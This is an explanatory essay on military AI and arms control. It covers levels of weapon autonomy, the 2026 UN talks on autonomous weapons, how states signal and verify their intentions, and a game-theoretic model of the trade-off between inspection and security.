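# Military AI and State Restraint: Verifying Intentions, Wartime Pressure and the Scale of Force

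## AI-enabled weapons and the purpose of arms control

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon or targeting system that uses artificial intelligence to help find, select or attack targets. Combatants have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* records that both armies in Ukraine use them for surveillance and targeting, and sometimes for the attack itself. Governments that build such weapons generally promise to keep them under human judgment and within the laws of war. The value of such a promise depends on how tasks are divided between the machine and a person.

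### Degrees of autonomy

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a screen, marks objects that look like military targets and suggests which unit could strike them. The weapon used may be an ordinary artillery shell. A person must decide to fire, but the software does not determine how carefully that person checks its suggestions.

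Other weapons act by themselves while an operator watches. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the gun's computer detects a missile, tracks it and opens fire without an order. A missile covers the last stretch to the ship in seconds, so the sailor watching can do little more than stop the gun from firing.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Harpy, an Israeli drone with a built-in warhead, has worked this way since the 1990s. A crew launches it towards an area where it expects enemy air defences, and the drone circles, searches for radar signals and dives on a transmitter that matches one in its library. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. Autonomous weapons therefore predate the current wave of AI, but AI has widened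 the range of things they can recognise, which now includes trucks and people as well as radar sets.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the usual shorthand for human control over a weapon. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as with a guided missile that steers itself to a target after launch. A human "on the loop" can monitor the weapon and halt it. A human is "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and engages targets alone. The primer points out that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. They are the Pentagon's categories, and states have not agreed on an international definition.

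That last point matters for anyone writing a rule. A small attack drone might have a camera, a radio link and an onboard program that recognises armoured vehicles. In one configuration, the drone finds a vehicle, sends the operator a picture and allows ten seconds to call off the attack. If the link fails, it turns for home. Changing one setting would make it carry on when the link fails. The airframe, explosive and camera would be the same, but as soon as an enemy jammed the radio, the operator would lose the veto and the drone would be an autonomous weapon. A software update could make the same change to a whole stockpile overnight without altering the outside of any drone.

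There is a strong military reason to make that change. According to the Congressional Research Service, the expected advantage of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where an enemy has degraded or cut communications. Supervised weapons stop being useful in those conditions. There is little evidence on how far armies have gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in some conflict zones, but not yet on a wide scale.

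### What arms control is for

In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as every kind of military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, or to reduce the cost of preparing for it. This is broader than getting rid of weapons, which is what the term is often taken to mean. The parties need not like or trust each other, or end up with fewer weapons. A telephone line between two capitals qualifies, and so might a deal that steers both sides towards missile submarines, which are hard to destroy in a surprise attack and so give neither side a reason to shoot first.

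Some negotiators have other aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes three schools by what each believes causes war. People who blame arms makers and the militarism around them want disarmament. People who blame particular weapons, above all those that reward striking first, want stability, and the essay places Schelling and Halperin in this school. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, through treaties that constrain a dangerous rival more than they constrain its opponents. Between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain pressed Japan into accepting a ten-to-six disadvantage in naval strength. Successful agreements have usually served several of these purposes at once, so a government's participation in negotiations proves little about its motives.

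The case for stability starts from the security dilemma. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each one arms for its own defence. Its neighbours cannot be sure why it is arming, so they arm too. The first state may have wanted only safety, but it now faces stronger neighbours, and all of them have spent more without becoming safer. The dilemma is worst where attack has the advantage over defence, because waiting is then dangerous, and it eases where a state can buy weapons that plainly serve only defence. Critics, whom *The Purposes of Arms Control* also covers, doubt that weapons can be clearly divided into offensive and defensive, or that a state can tell which kind its rival has deployed. Drones seem to support the critics. A government that sees its neighbour buy ten thousand drones for border defence cannot tell from the purchase whether they will wait for an operator's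 command or attack on their own. If it prepares for the worse case, the neighbour has to respond.

An agreement can break this spiral only if each side can find out whether the other is keeping it, which takes both monitoring and verification. Monitoring is gathering information about what another state has or does. Verification is judging from that information whether the state is complying with a rule. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and missile defences in 1972, each monitored the other with its own satellites. A photograph could show how many missile silos were in a field, but a government had to judge whether that number broke the agreement, considering the wording of the text, the quality of the picture and how much doubt it would accept.

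Good monitoring does not guarantee good verification. Analysts might use satellite images to count every drone outside a depot and still not know whether a human can veto the drones' attacks. Access to the software would reveal more, but it might also show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. The 1972 agreements were easier to verify because they set numerical limits, and because silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for something else. A promise to keep a human in control is harder to verify because it concerns how people act when the weapon is used.

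### The law in December 2026

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply to AI-enabled weapons as to any other weapons. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions to spare civilians. But no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and no existing treaty requires a human to pick the target. Promises to keep humans in charge rest on national policy, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and on statements like the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US State Department issued this non-binding declaration in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024.

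Governments disagree on whether this is enough. At the November 2026 talks in Geneva, according to the legal news service Jurist, Russia contended that humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, while most participating governments maintained that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States has gone further in defending the weapons, arguing in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service that automated functions can let a weapon strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If the law concerns only results, a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier satisfies it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over force, and a machine's accuracy does not meet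 that demand. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, so better test results for the weapons would not resolve their disagreement.

The main forum for the argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols covers a particular kind of weapon or hazard. The last to ban a weapon outright was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. CCW members began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. At the review conference of December 2021, the ICRC and several campaign groups pressed for treaty negotiations, but states agreed only to continue discussions (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021).

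The next review conference, the seventh, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with much more support for a treaty. In October, 50 states including France, Germany and Italy had called for a strict mandate, according to *Guardian* reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of the year. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push at the conference. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

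Russia and the United States opposed this in different ways. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing reports by Politico and NPR, recounts that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers, including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), an AFP report, describes the countries that have the technology as reluctant to accept restrictions. This is consistent with their interests, since countries that are ahead, or expect to be, lose the most from a ban.

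A minority could prevail because the CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any one party can block a proposal. The majority therefore had to keep rewriting its text until Russia and the United States would let it pass. Løvold (2026) follows the drafts through the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and his verdict on the outcome reflects that, but his account of the wording is the most detailed. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By the final night, the "protocol" had become an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and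 restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

On 21 November, states adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", and said the work would take two years. ABC News also reported that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Group of Governmental Experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide at the end whether it will be binding.

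The majority got the date it wanted but not the protocol. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both reactions are fair. After more than a decade of discussing autonomous weapons, states now have an instruction to put something in writing, and its wording does not rule out a treaty. But any party can still refuse a treaty in 2028, and the two governments that did most to weaken the text have given no sign of changing their minds.

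Decision-support systems mostly fall outside this process because a person approves the target. Wider UN discussions of military AI in Geneva earlier in 2026 also produced no consensus. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill.

### Three questions

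Even a binding protocol would leave three questions open. The first is whether other states, or a government's own citizens, can check that it is telling the truth when it promises to limit its AI-enabled weapons. The CCW has no inspectors of its own, and states could sign a rule on human control without any means of showing that they keep it. The second is whether a government would keep its promise in a war, especially one it was losing. The third is whether handing more of the work of war to machines allows a state to do more harm than it otherwise could.

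## Can a government's intentions be known?

On 20 November 2026, the day before the Geneva conference ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two presidents had just met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quoted Bessent as referring to decisions made by "SI". That presumably means "super intelligence", which the two leaders had agreed to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump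 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It is unclear whether the agreement covers a program that recognises trucks from a small drone.

Even if both presidents meant what they said, a defence planner in Tokyo could not rely on Xi's sincerity alone to predict what Chinese drones would do in a war. "Intention" covers at least four things, and a government can be honest about one of them while misleading everyone about the rest.

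### Four kinds of intention

A government's intentions can mean its leader's present aims, the written policy it has issued to its forces, the operational plans those forces have trained, equipped and programmed for, or what it would do if it were losing. Even the government may not know the last of these, since a cabinet that has never faced defeat can only guess how it would behave.

A state might sincerely plan to keep a human in control of its drones except when the enemy jams its radio links. The president wants a person to approve every attack and says so in public. The written policy calls for human judgment over the use of force. But the plan lets the drones carry on alone when the link drops, because otherwise they would be useless against an enemy with good jammers. In a major war, with jamming along the whole front, this exception could cover most of the fighting. If the state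 were losing, its commanders might let the drones operate alone even when the link still worked.

A foreign intelligence service could bug the president's office, confirm that the president's promise of restraint was sincere, and still wrongly predict how the war would be fought. It would learn more from the setting that controls what a drone does when it loses contact.

American policy has a similar gap between what people say and what the rules require. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a US requirement for a human in the loop, but no such requirement exists. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by deciding when and where to launch an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version of the directive addressed jamming only for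 semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and lost communications, it was not to choose new targets by itself. Senior officials reviewed autonomous weapons through a separate process.

### The sceptical argument

Some scholars of international relations think that no government can know another's intentions well enough to rely on them. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) and Sebastian Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) are the best-known statements of this view. The argument has four premises:

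1. Intentions are private. They exist in the minds of a few people, and outsiders cannot inspect them.
2. Governments gain by misrepresenting them. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* argued that leaders have private information about their strength and their willingness to fight, and that they have reasons to distort it when they bargain.
3. Intentions can change. A government that is peaceful today may not be peaceful in ten years, when its neighbours are weaker or someone else is in office.
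4. Governments are made of people who disagree, so there may be no single intention to find.

The sceptics conclude that a prudent state should prepare for what its rivals could do, whatever they say they want.

The usual answer to the first premise is that a government's plans leave evidence that other governments can observe. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act that an honest government and a dishonest one can produce equally easily. An index is evidence that observers believe a government cannot easily manipulate, because it is tied to the government's capabilities or intentions. A speech about human control is a signal, while months of training drone operators to work under heavy jamming is closer to an index, since an army that expected its drones to fly alone would have less reason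 to fund the training. Jervis also warned that a clever deceiver will try to manipulate whatever its rival treats as an index.

AI makes good indices of a state's intentions harder to find. A data centre, for example, reveals less about those intentions than a shipyard building landing craft does. Hickey (2024) argued in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models, large AI models that users can adapt to many tasks, make it cheaper to turn civilian software to military use, and so harder to tell why another state is developing these models.

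Fearon himself partly answered the second premise. If governments have reasons to lie, their statements are weak evidence of their intentions, but some acts would be too damaging for a liar to copy. Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), using the end of the Cold War as his main case. Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating the Soviet Union's intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan and announced in December 1988 that he would cut the army by 500,000 men. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have been unlikely to do all that, and Western governments gradually concluded that Gorbachev had no such hope. However, the Soviet economy may have left him little choice, and an act shows less about a government's aims if the government could hardly have avoided it.

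Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) offers a way to answer the third premise. Glaser distinguishes a state's motives, such as greed for territory or a wish for security, from the policies it adopts in particular circumstances. Policies may change quickly while motives stay fairly steady, so a rival that understands the motives can often predict the change. The jammed drone fits this account well, because the state's behaviour changes according to a rule when the link fails, and anyone who knew the rule would expect the change.

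Recent American history gives the sceptics stronger evidence. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and made no major change until January 2023, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The president also rescinded his predecessor's memorandum on AI in national security, according to a White House fact sheet issued that month, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A foreign government that had relied on the old documents to judge American intentions would have had to reassess them.

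Against the fourth premise, Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that public disagreement can be informative. Democracies argue over military policy in legislatures, elections and newspapers, so outsiders can see which faction is winning and how large its majority is. They can learn less this way about China, where such arguments mostly take place in private. Public debate is also informative only if the participants know what the policy is, and Horowitz's complaint casts some doubt on whether they do.

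The replies leave governments uncertain about each other's intentions, but Glaser's theory does not require certainty. A government choosing how many drones to buy can act on a judgment that its neighbour is probably peaceful, just as it acts on uncertain estimates of the neighbour's strength. The disagreement is about how bad a mistake would be. A 90% chance that the neighbour is peaceful may be enough if misplaced trust would lose the government a few border posts, but it seems too low if the government would lose its capital. In that case, the sceptics' advice to plan for capabilities is hard to reject.

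Bad intentions are also easier to establish than good ones. Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that agreements with Russia and China cannot work because both want to overturn the existing international order. His pessimism differs from Rosato's because he thinks he knows what the rivals want, having inferred it from Soviet and Russian treaty violations and from Russia's and China's nuclear build-ups. The inference is reasonable as far as it goes. Cheating on a treaty is strong evidence of bad intentions, since a state content with the treaty would have little reason to cheat, but compliance is weaker evidence of good ones, since a hostile state may comply while it waits for a better moment.

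### What governments look at

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. In each case, she examines which evidence leaders and intelligence services cited when they explained what they thought the other side wanted.

Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meeting their foreign counterparts. After his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain believed that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped persuade him, correctly, that the Soviet Union was changing. Carter's advisers disagreed about what the Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa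 meant. Neither leaders nor intelligence services consistently gave costly acts as much weight as theorists would have expected.

Three cases cannot establish a general law, but the pattern is worrying for military AI. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, warns that military capabilities will be harder to judge as they come to depend more on software, though it allows that AI could also help intelligence services to see more. If the warning is right, analysts will lose some of their best evidence. Leaders will still have their impressions of each other, which misled Chamberlain even though they served Reagan well. The understanding between Trump and Xi rests heavily on such impressions.

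### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* describes two ways to send one. A government ties its hands if it makes breaking its word harmful to itself, for example by making a public promise that voters or allies will hold it to. It sinks costs if it spends money up front that it can't recover whatever it does later, for example by building fortifications. Many acts do both. Mobilising an army costs money now and makes backing down embarrassing.

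Suppose that a state's drones can recognise targets by themselves. The state offers to remove the recognition hardware in front of its rival, so that no drone could attack without an operator. If the rival believes that the state has restrained aims, it will cancel its own similar fleet, and the state will gain 3 (the units are arbitrary). A restrained state loses 1 by removing the hardware, because its drones become less useful under jamming. An aggressive state loses 4, because its war plan depends on sending thousands of drones across the border to attack without operators.

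The restrained state gains 3 from being believed and loses 1 by signaling, a net gain of 2, so it signals. The aggressive state would have a net loss of 1, so it does not. The rival can therefore tell them apart. In general, a signal separates the two kinds of state only if being believed is worth more than the restrained state loses by signaling and less than the aggressive state would lose.

| Situation | Value of being believed | Restrained state's cost and net gain | Aggressive state's cost and net gain | Who signals |
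|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, hardware removed | 3 | 1, gains 2 | 4, loses 1 | Restrained state only |
| War, hardware removed | 6 | 1, gains 5 | 4, gains 2 | Both |
| Peace, software setting changed | 3 | 0.2, gains 2.8 | 0.5, gains 2.5 | Both |

War can raise the value of being believed, perhaps to 6, if the enemy will respond by keeping its own drones under human control and allies will keep sending ammunition. The aggressive state then strips its drones of autonomy too and looks for another way to exploit the trust it has won. A rival that initially thought the two kinds of state equally likely still thinks so after seeing the signal, because both would send it.

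The signal also fails in peacetime if a state loses little by sending it. Setting the drones to fly home when they lose contact might mean a loss of 0.2 for a restrained state and 0.5 for an aggressive one, since either could switch the setting back overnight. Both would accept that loss for a prize of 3. The aggressive state loses more than twice as much as the restrained one, but this difference matters only if the aggressive state's loss exceeds the prize.

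Real signals usually fall between these cases. If a restrained state would always send a signal and an aggressive state would send it one time in four, a rival that put the chance of restraint at 50% should raise it to 80% after seeing the signal. The absence of a signal can also be ambiguous. If the restrained state would lose 3.5 by stripping its drones, because a third country was threatening it, neither kind of state would accept that loss for a prize of 3, so the rival would be wrong to treat a refusal as proof of hostility.

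In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that this last problem is common, and that states generally find it harder to show peaceful aims than willingness to fight. A leader who means to carry out a threat loses nothing by backing it with a public promise. Most acts that would reassure a rival, such as cutting forces or giving up efficient offensive weapons, leave even a peaceful state more vulnerable. Rising powers face a further difficulty, because a weak state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well until it is strong. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when American observers could read its cooperation as a sign that it was content or that it was waiting to grow stronger.

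Yoder also points out that a rival may not know which of a state's concerns explains its behaviour. A government may keep humans in charge of its drones because it accepts limits on force, or because its recognition software often mistakes tractors for tanks. In the second case, the restraint would last until the software improved.

Public promises can be less credible when they are meant to reassure an enemy, because voters may not mind if a president breaks them, especially if doing so helps to win a war. Voters may still punish a president who threatens an enemy and then backs down. The experimental evidence is mixed. Yoder cites studies in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, or did not punish broken assurances at all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a survey experiment that found the penalty could be enough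 to make assurances credible.

Patell and Guest analyse an extreme version of the problem, in which one state may soon have AI powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals. In their model, the state is either restrained or aggressive, and it sends a signal of size *m*. The rival then decides whether to attack at once, which would inflict a loss of *c* on each side. If the rival holds back, the state acquires its advantage and can exploit it for a gain of *V*, which only the aggressive type values. When the signal is a sunk cost, both types lose the same *m* by sending it, and no signal separates them. The aggressive state wants to avoid an early attack at least as much as the restrained one does, because an attack would also deprive it of the chance to gain *V*. The drone example avoids this result only because the aggressive state loses more by stripping the hardware.

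When a state ties its hands in the model, it loses *m* only if it breaks its promise, so even an aggressive state keeps the promise if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Both types make the same promise, so the rival still cannot tell which it faces, but it does not need to because neither would gain by cheating. Laws and contracts that bind a government in advance rely on the same effect. Making *m* large enough is difficult. A government that would lose 2 by breaking a pledge will keep it while breaking it would gain only 1, but not once a losing war has raised the gain to 5.

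### Signals in military AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It uses four categories from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). Two are tying hands and sinking costs. The others are installment costs, which a government commits itself to incur in the future, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start and can partly recover depending on what it does later. The study gives policy statements and votes in international bodies as examples of tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Its installment costs include continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres, and its reducible costs include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

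These categories describe when a government pays, but they do not show whether an aggressive government would pay more than a restrained one. A testing centre is expensive, but it would make weapons more reliable, so a state planning a surprise attack would want one too. In Ukraine, both armies fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep the operator in contact however heavy the jamming. A state that bought such drones would be paying to keep a person involved, but it might be buying them simply because they hit their targets. Yoder makes the same point about defensive weapons in general, arguing that even many states with hostile aims will make the reassuring choice when it is also the most effective one.

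### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures can be useful without exposing liars. States take these steps, alone or together, to build trust and prevent a war that nobody intended, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. CNAS gives the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a Cold War example. American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and the agreement gave their captains rules for avoiding collisions and dangerous manoeuvres.

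Drones also create a need for direct communication between governments. A commander can tell a human patrol to defend a disputed border without starting a war, and expect it to use judgment. CNAS points out that an autonomous system will follow its programming even in a situation its programmers did not foresee. If it fires, the other side may mistake the result of a software rule for a political decision. A phone call explaining the error could then prevent a war.

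The United States and China have taken a step in this direction by agreeing to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in September 2026. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the agreement as making good use of "AI dialogue mechanisms" (*Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Other proposals go further. Suggestions from a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, included sharing information about accidents, publishing descriptions of AI models and running joint exercises (Lohn, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2023).

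A hotline helps two governments that both want to avoid an accidental war. It helps much less if one of them is planning a deliberate attack, because that government could also call and blame a malfunction. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that the more Americans stress the importance of a hotline, the more useful it becomes for China to leave a call unanswered as a show of resolve. He adds that officials who seem eager for arms control may lead the other side to expect concessions elsewhere.

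### The 2023 Political Declaration

With the 2023 Political Declaration, the United States tried to get governments to state their intentions on military AI jointly. It launched the declaration that February in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The ten measures cover legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, rigorous testing, training for users, and the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended, but none requires a person to approve an attack.

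Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain how little the declaration exposes a government to outside checks. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop it. The declaration asks states to make the methods, data and documentation behind their systems auditable by "their relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks add that this was not meant to give the same access to anyone outside a state's own defence establishment. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each state decides what is appropriate.

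States found the Declaration easy to join. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023 that 45 countries had joined, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, but not China. By March 2024, 54 had joined, and the endorsing states were planning three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Such meetings might in time have made the promises more specific and harder to abandon.

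Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* records that the process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025. That October, the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that it could lead to global control over the technology and over American forces. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome of the third REAIM summit in February 2026. The Singapore research school RSIS (2026) counted 40 endorsements, down from more than 60 at the previous summit. Even the outcome document asked states to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security", as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported.

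The Declaration was therefore a weak signal when governments signed it, and the country that wrote it could drop the process with few consequences. The American reversal is somewhat more informative than the original endorsement, but not conclusive. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), relaying the *Washington Post*, reported in September that American and Russian negotiators had taken several safeguards out of the draft text on autonomous weapons. A government would do that if it planned to let its weapons attack on their own, but also if it meant to keep people in charge and objected to the UN telling it how.

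### What would be expensive to fake

A dishonest state could easily do most of what governments have offered so far as evidence of their intentions. It could announce an understanding after a summit, endorse a declaration or open a hotline without changing any of its drones. A written directive is slightly better evidence, because thousands of officers have to read it and some of them would notice if the government ignored it, but a president can replace it in a few months.

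Spending on people is harder to fake. An army that keeps a large corps of operators, trains them under jamming and promotes officers who halt doubtful attacks is working year after year to make human control workable. An aggressive state might still do this, since operators are useful in most wars, but it would be less willing to let them slow down its attacks. A rival could observe some of this through exercises, budgets and recruitment.

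The signal of restraint that would be hardest to fake is building drones without the hardware to recognise and choose targets, and leaving the factories unable to add it quickly. A state that planned to use autonomous weapons in a war would be giving up the capability it most wanted. An honest state would also lose something, since its drones would be of little use whenever the enemy cut the link to their operators, and it would hesitate to do this while its neighbours kept the hardware in theirs. It would also have to prove that the hardware was gone. Inspection could replace trust, but an inspector who opened a drone to check might also learn how to jam its radio.

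## Why proving compliance can endanger the state that proves it

Access that proves a state is complying may also expose its military weaknesses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, though rivals that arm at the same pace would be richer if they had agreed not to. The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government that wants to show it is not cheating can let the other side inspect. Inspectors who could visit any site at any time would catch a violation early enough for the other state to respond, so that state would not need to trust that the inspected government's aims were peaceful.

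If so, governments could stop guessing at each other's intentions. But they rarely accept inspections on that scale, even when a deal would leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why.

### A model of inspections

The model has two states. State A monitors, and state B could arm. They dispute something, such as a territory, that yields 1 unit of value each round, which they split. The game has no last round, and both states value a unit now more than a unit later.

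A begins each round by offering B a share or by taking costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up, all of which count as "conflict" in the model. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. Rejecting the offer also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. A successful attempt becomes public at once, and A has to offer more from then on. A may also detect an unsuccessful attempt, and inspectors make this more likely.

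Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A promises B a larger share in return. The table defines the symbols and gives their values for the example below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of 1 unit received next round | 0.95 |
| T | Total value of all rounds, equal to 1/(1 − δ) | 20 |
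| k | B's cost of trying to arm for one round | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.12 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded | 0.3 without inspectors |
| a | What A gets if the deal collapses | 14 without inspectors |
| b | What B gets if A catches it cheating | 5 without inspectors |
| c | What B gets with no deal and no inspectors | 5 |
| n | What B gets from conflict once it is newly armed | 12 |
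| S | Surplus that a deal creates, equal to T − a − b | 1 |

A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement ensures that B will not cheat:

δ × (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ δλ(n − b) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm, which is the chance that arming succeeds, multiplied by how much better off B would then be than if A had caught it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. S is the most that A can offer B for complying without A preferring to walk away, and B loses it if A detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and becomes public. Coe and Vaynman derive this condition for a deal without inspectors in Proposition 2. Proposition 3 applies it to a deal with inspectors, who raise τ but may also change *a* and *b*.

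Proposition 3 adds the security requirement, which ensures that A will not exploit what it learns:

a + λn + (1 − λ)c − k/δ ≤ T

A must get at least *a* from the deal, or it will use the inspectors' information to attack. The other terms on the left are what B could expect if it expelled the inspectors and started to arm, so B must get at least that much. If the two amounts add up to more than T, no division of T will satisfy both states. The more the inspectors reveal about B's weaknesses, the larger *a* becomes and the harder it is to satisfy both.

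### An illustrative example

With the values in the table, A would rather fight than let B arm. Conflict leaves A with 14 of the 20 units at stake and B with 5, destroying 1 unit that a deal could save.

Suppose A relies on its own spies and satellites. If B tries to arm, it can expect to gain 0.95 × 0.12 × (12 − 5) − 0.1, or about 0.70. The chance that A finds out is 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.88, or about 0.38, so B risks only about 0.36. B will therefore cheat, and A will expect this and not make the deal. Detection would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.70 to deter B.

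Inspectors could raise detection that far, but they might also see B's air defences. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in detection shifts 0.05 of the value of conflict from B to A. A deal is then possible if detection is between about 0.73 and 0.83. The minimum is a little higher than before because a better-informed A can insist on a larger share, which makes arming more attractive to B. At 0.8, for instance, conflict is worth 14.25 to A, so B can have at most 5.75. If B expelled the inspectors and tried to arm, it would have a 12% chance of getting 12 and an 88% chance of getting 5, which is worth about 5.73 after the cost, slightly less than the 5.75 it could get by staying in the deal.

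Now suppose that the inspectors reveal twice as much, so that each increase of 0.1 in detection shifts 0.1 of conflict value to A. Deterring B requires detection of at least 0.76, but the deal is secure only below about 0.57. At 0.8, conflict is worth 14.5 to A, which leaves B at most 5.5, and B would do better by expelling the inspectors. At 0.55, B could safely let them stay but would arm secretly. No level of inspection both deters B and keeps the deal secure, although both states would still like to save the unit that conflict destroys.

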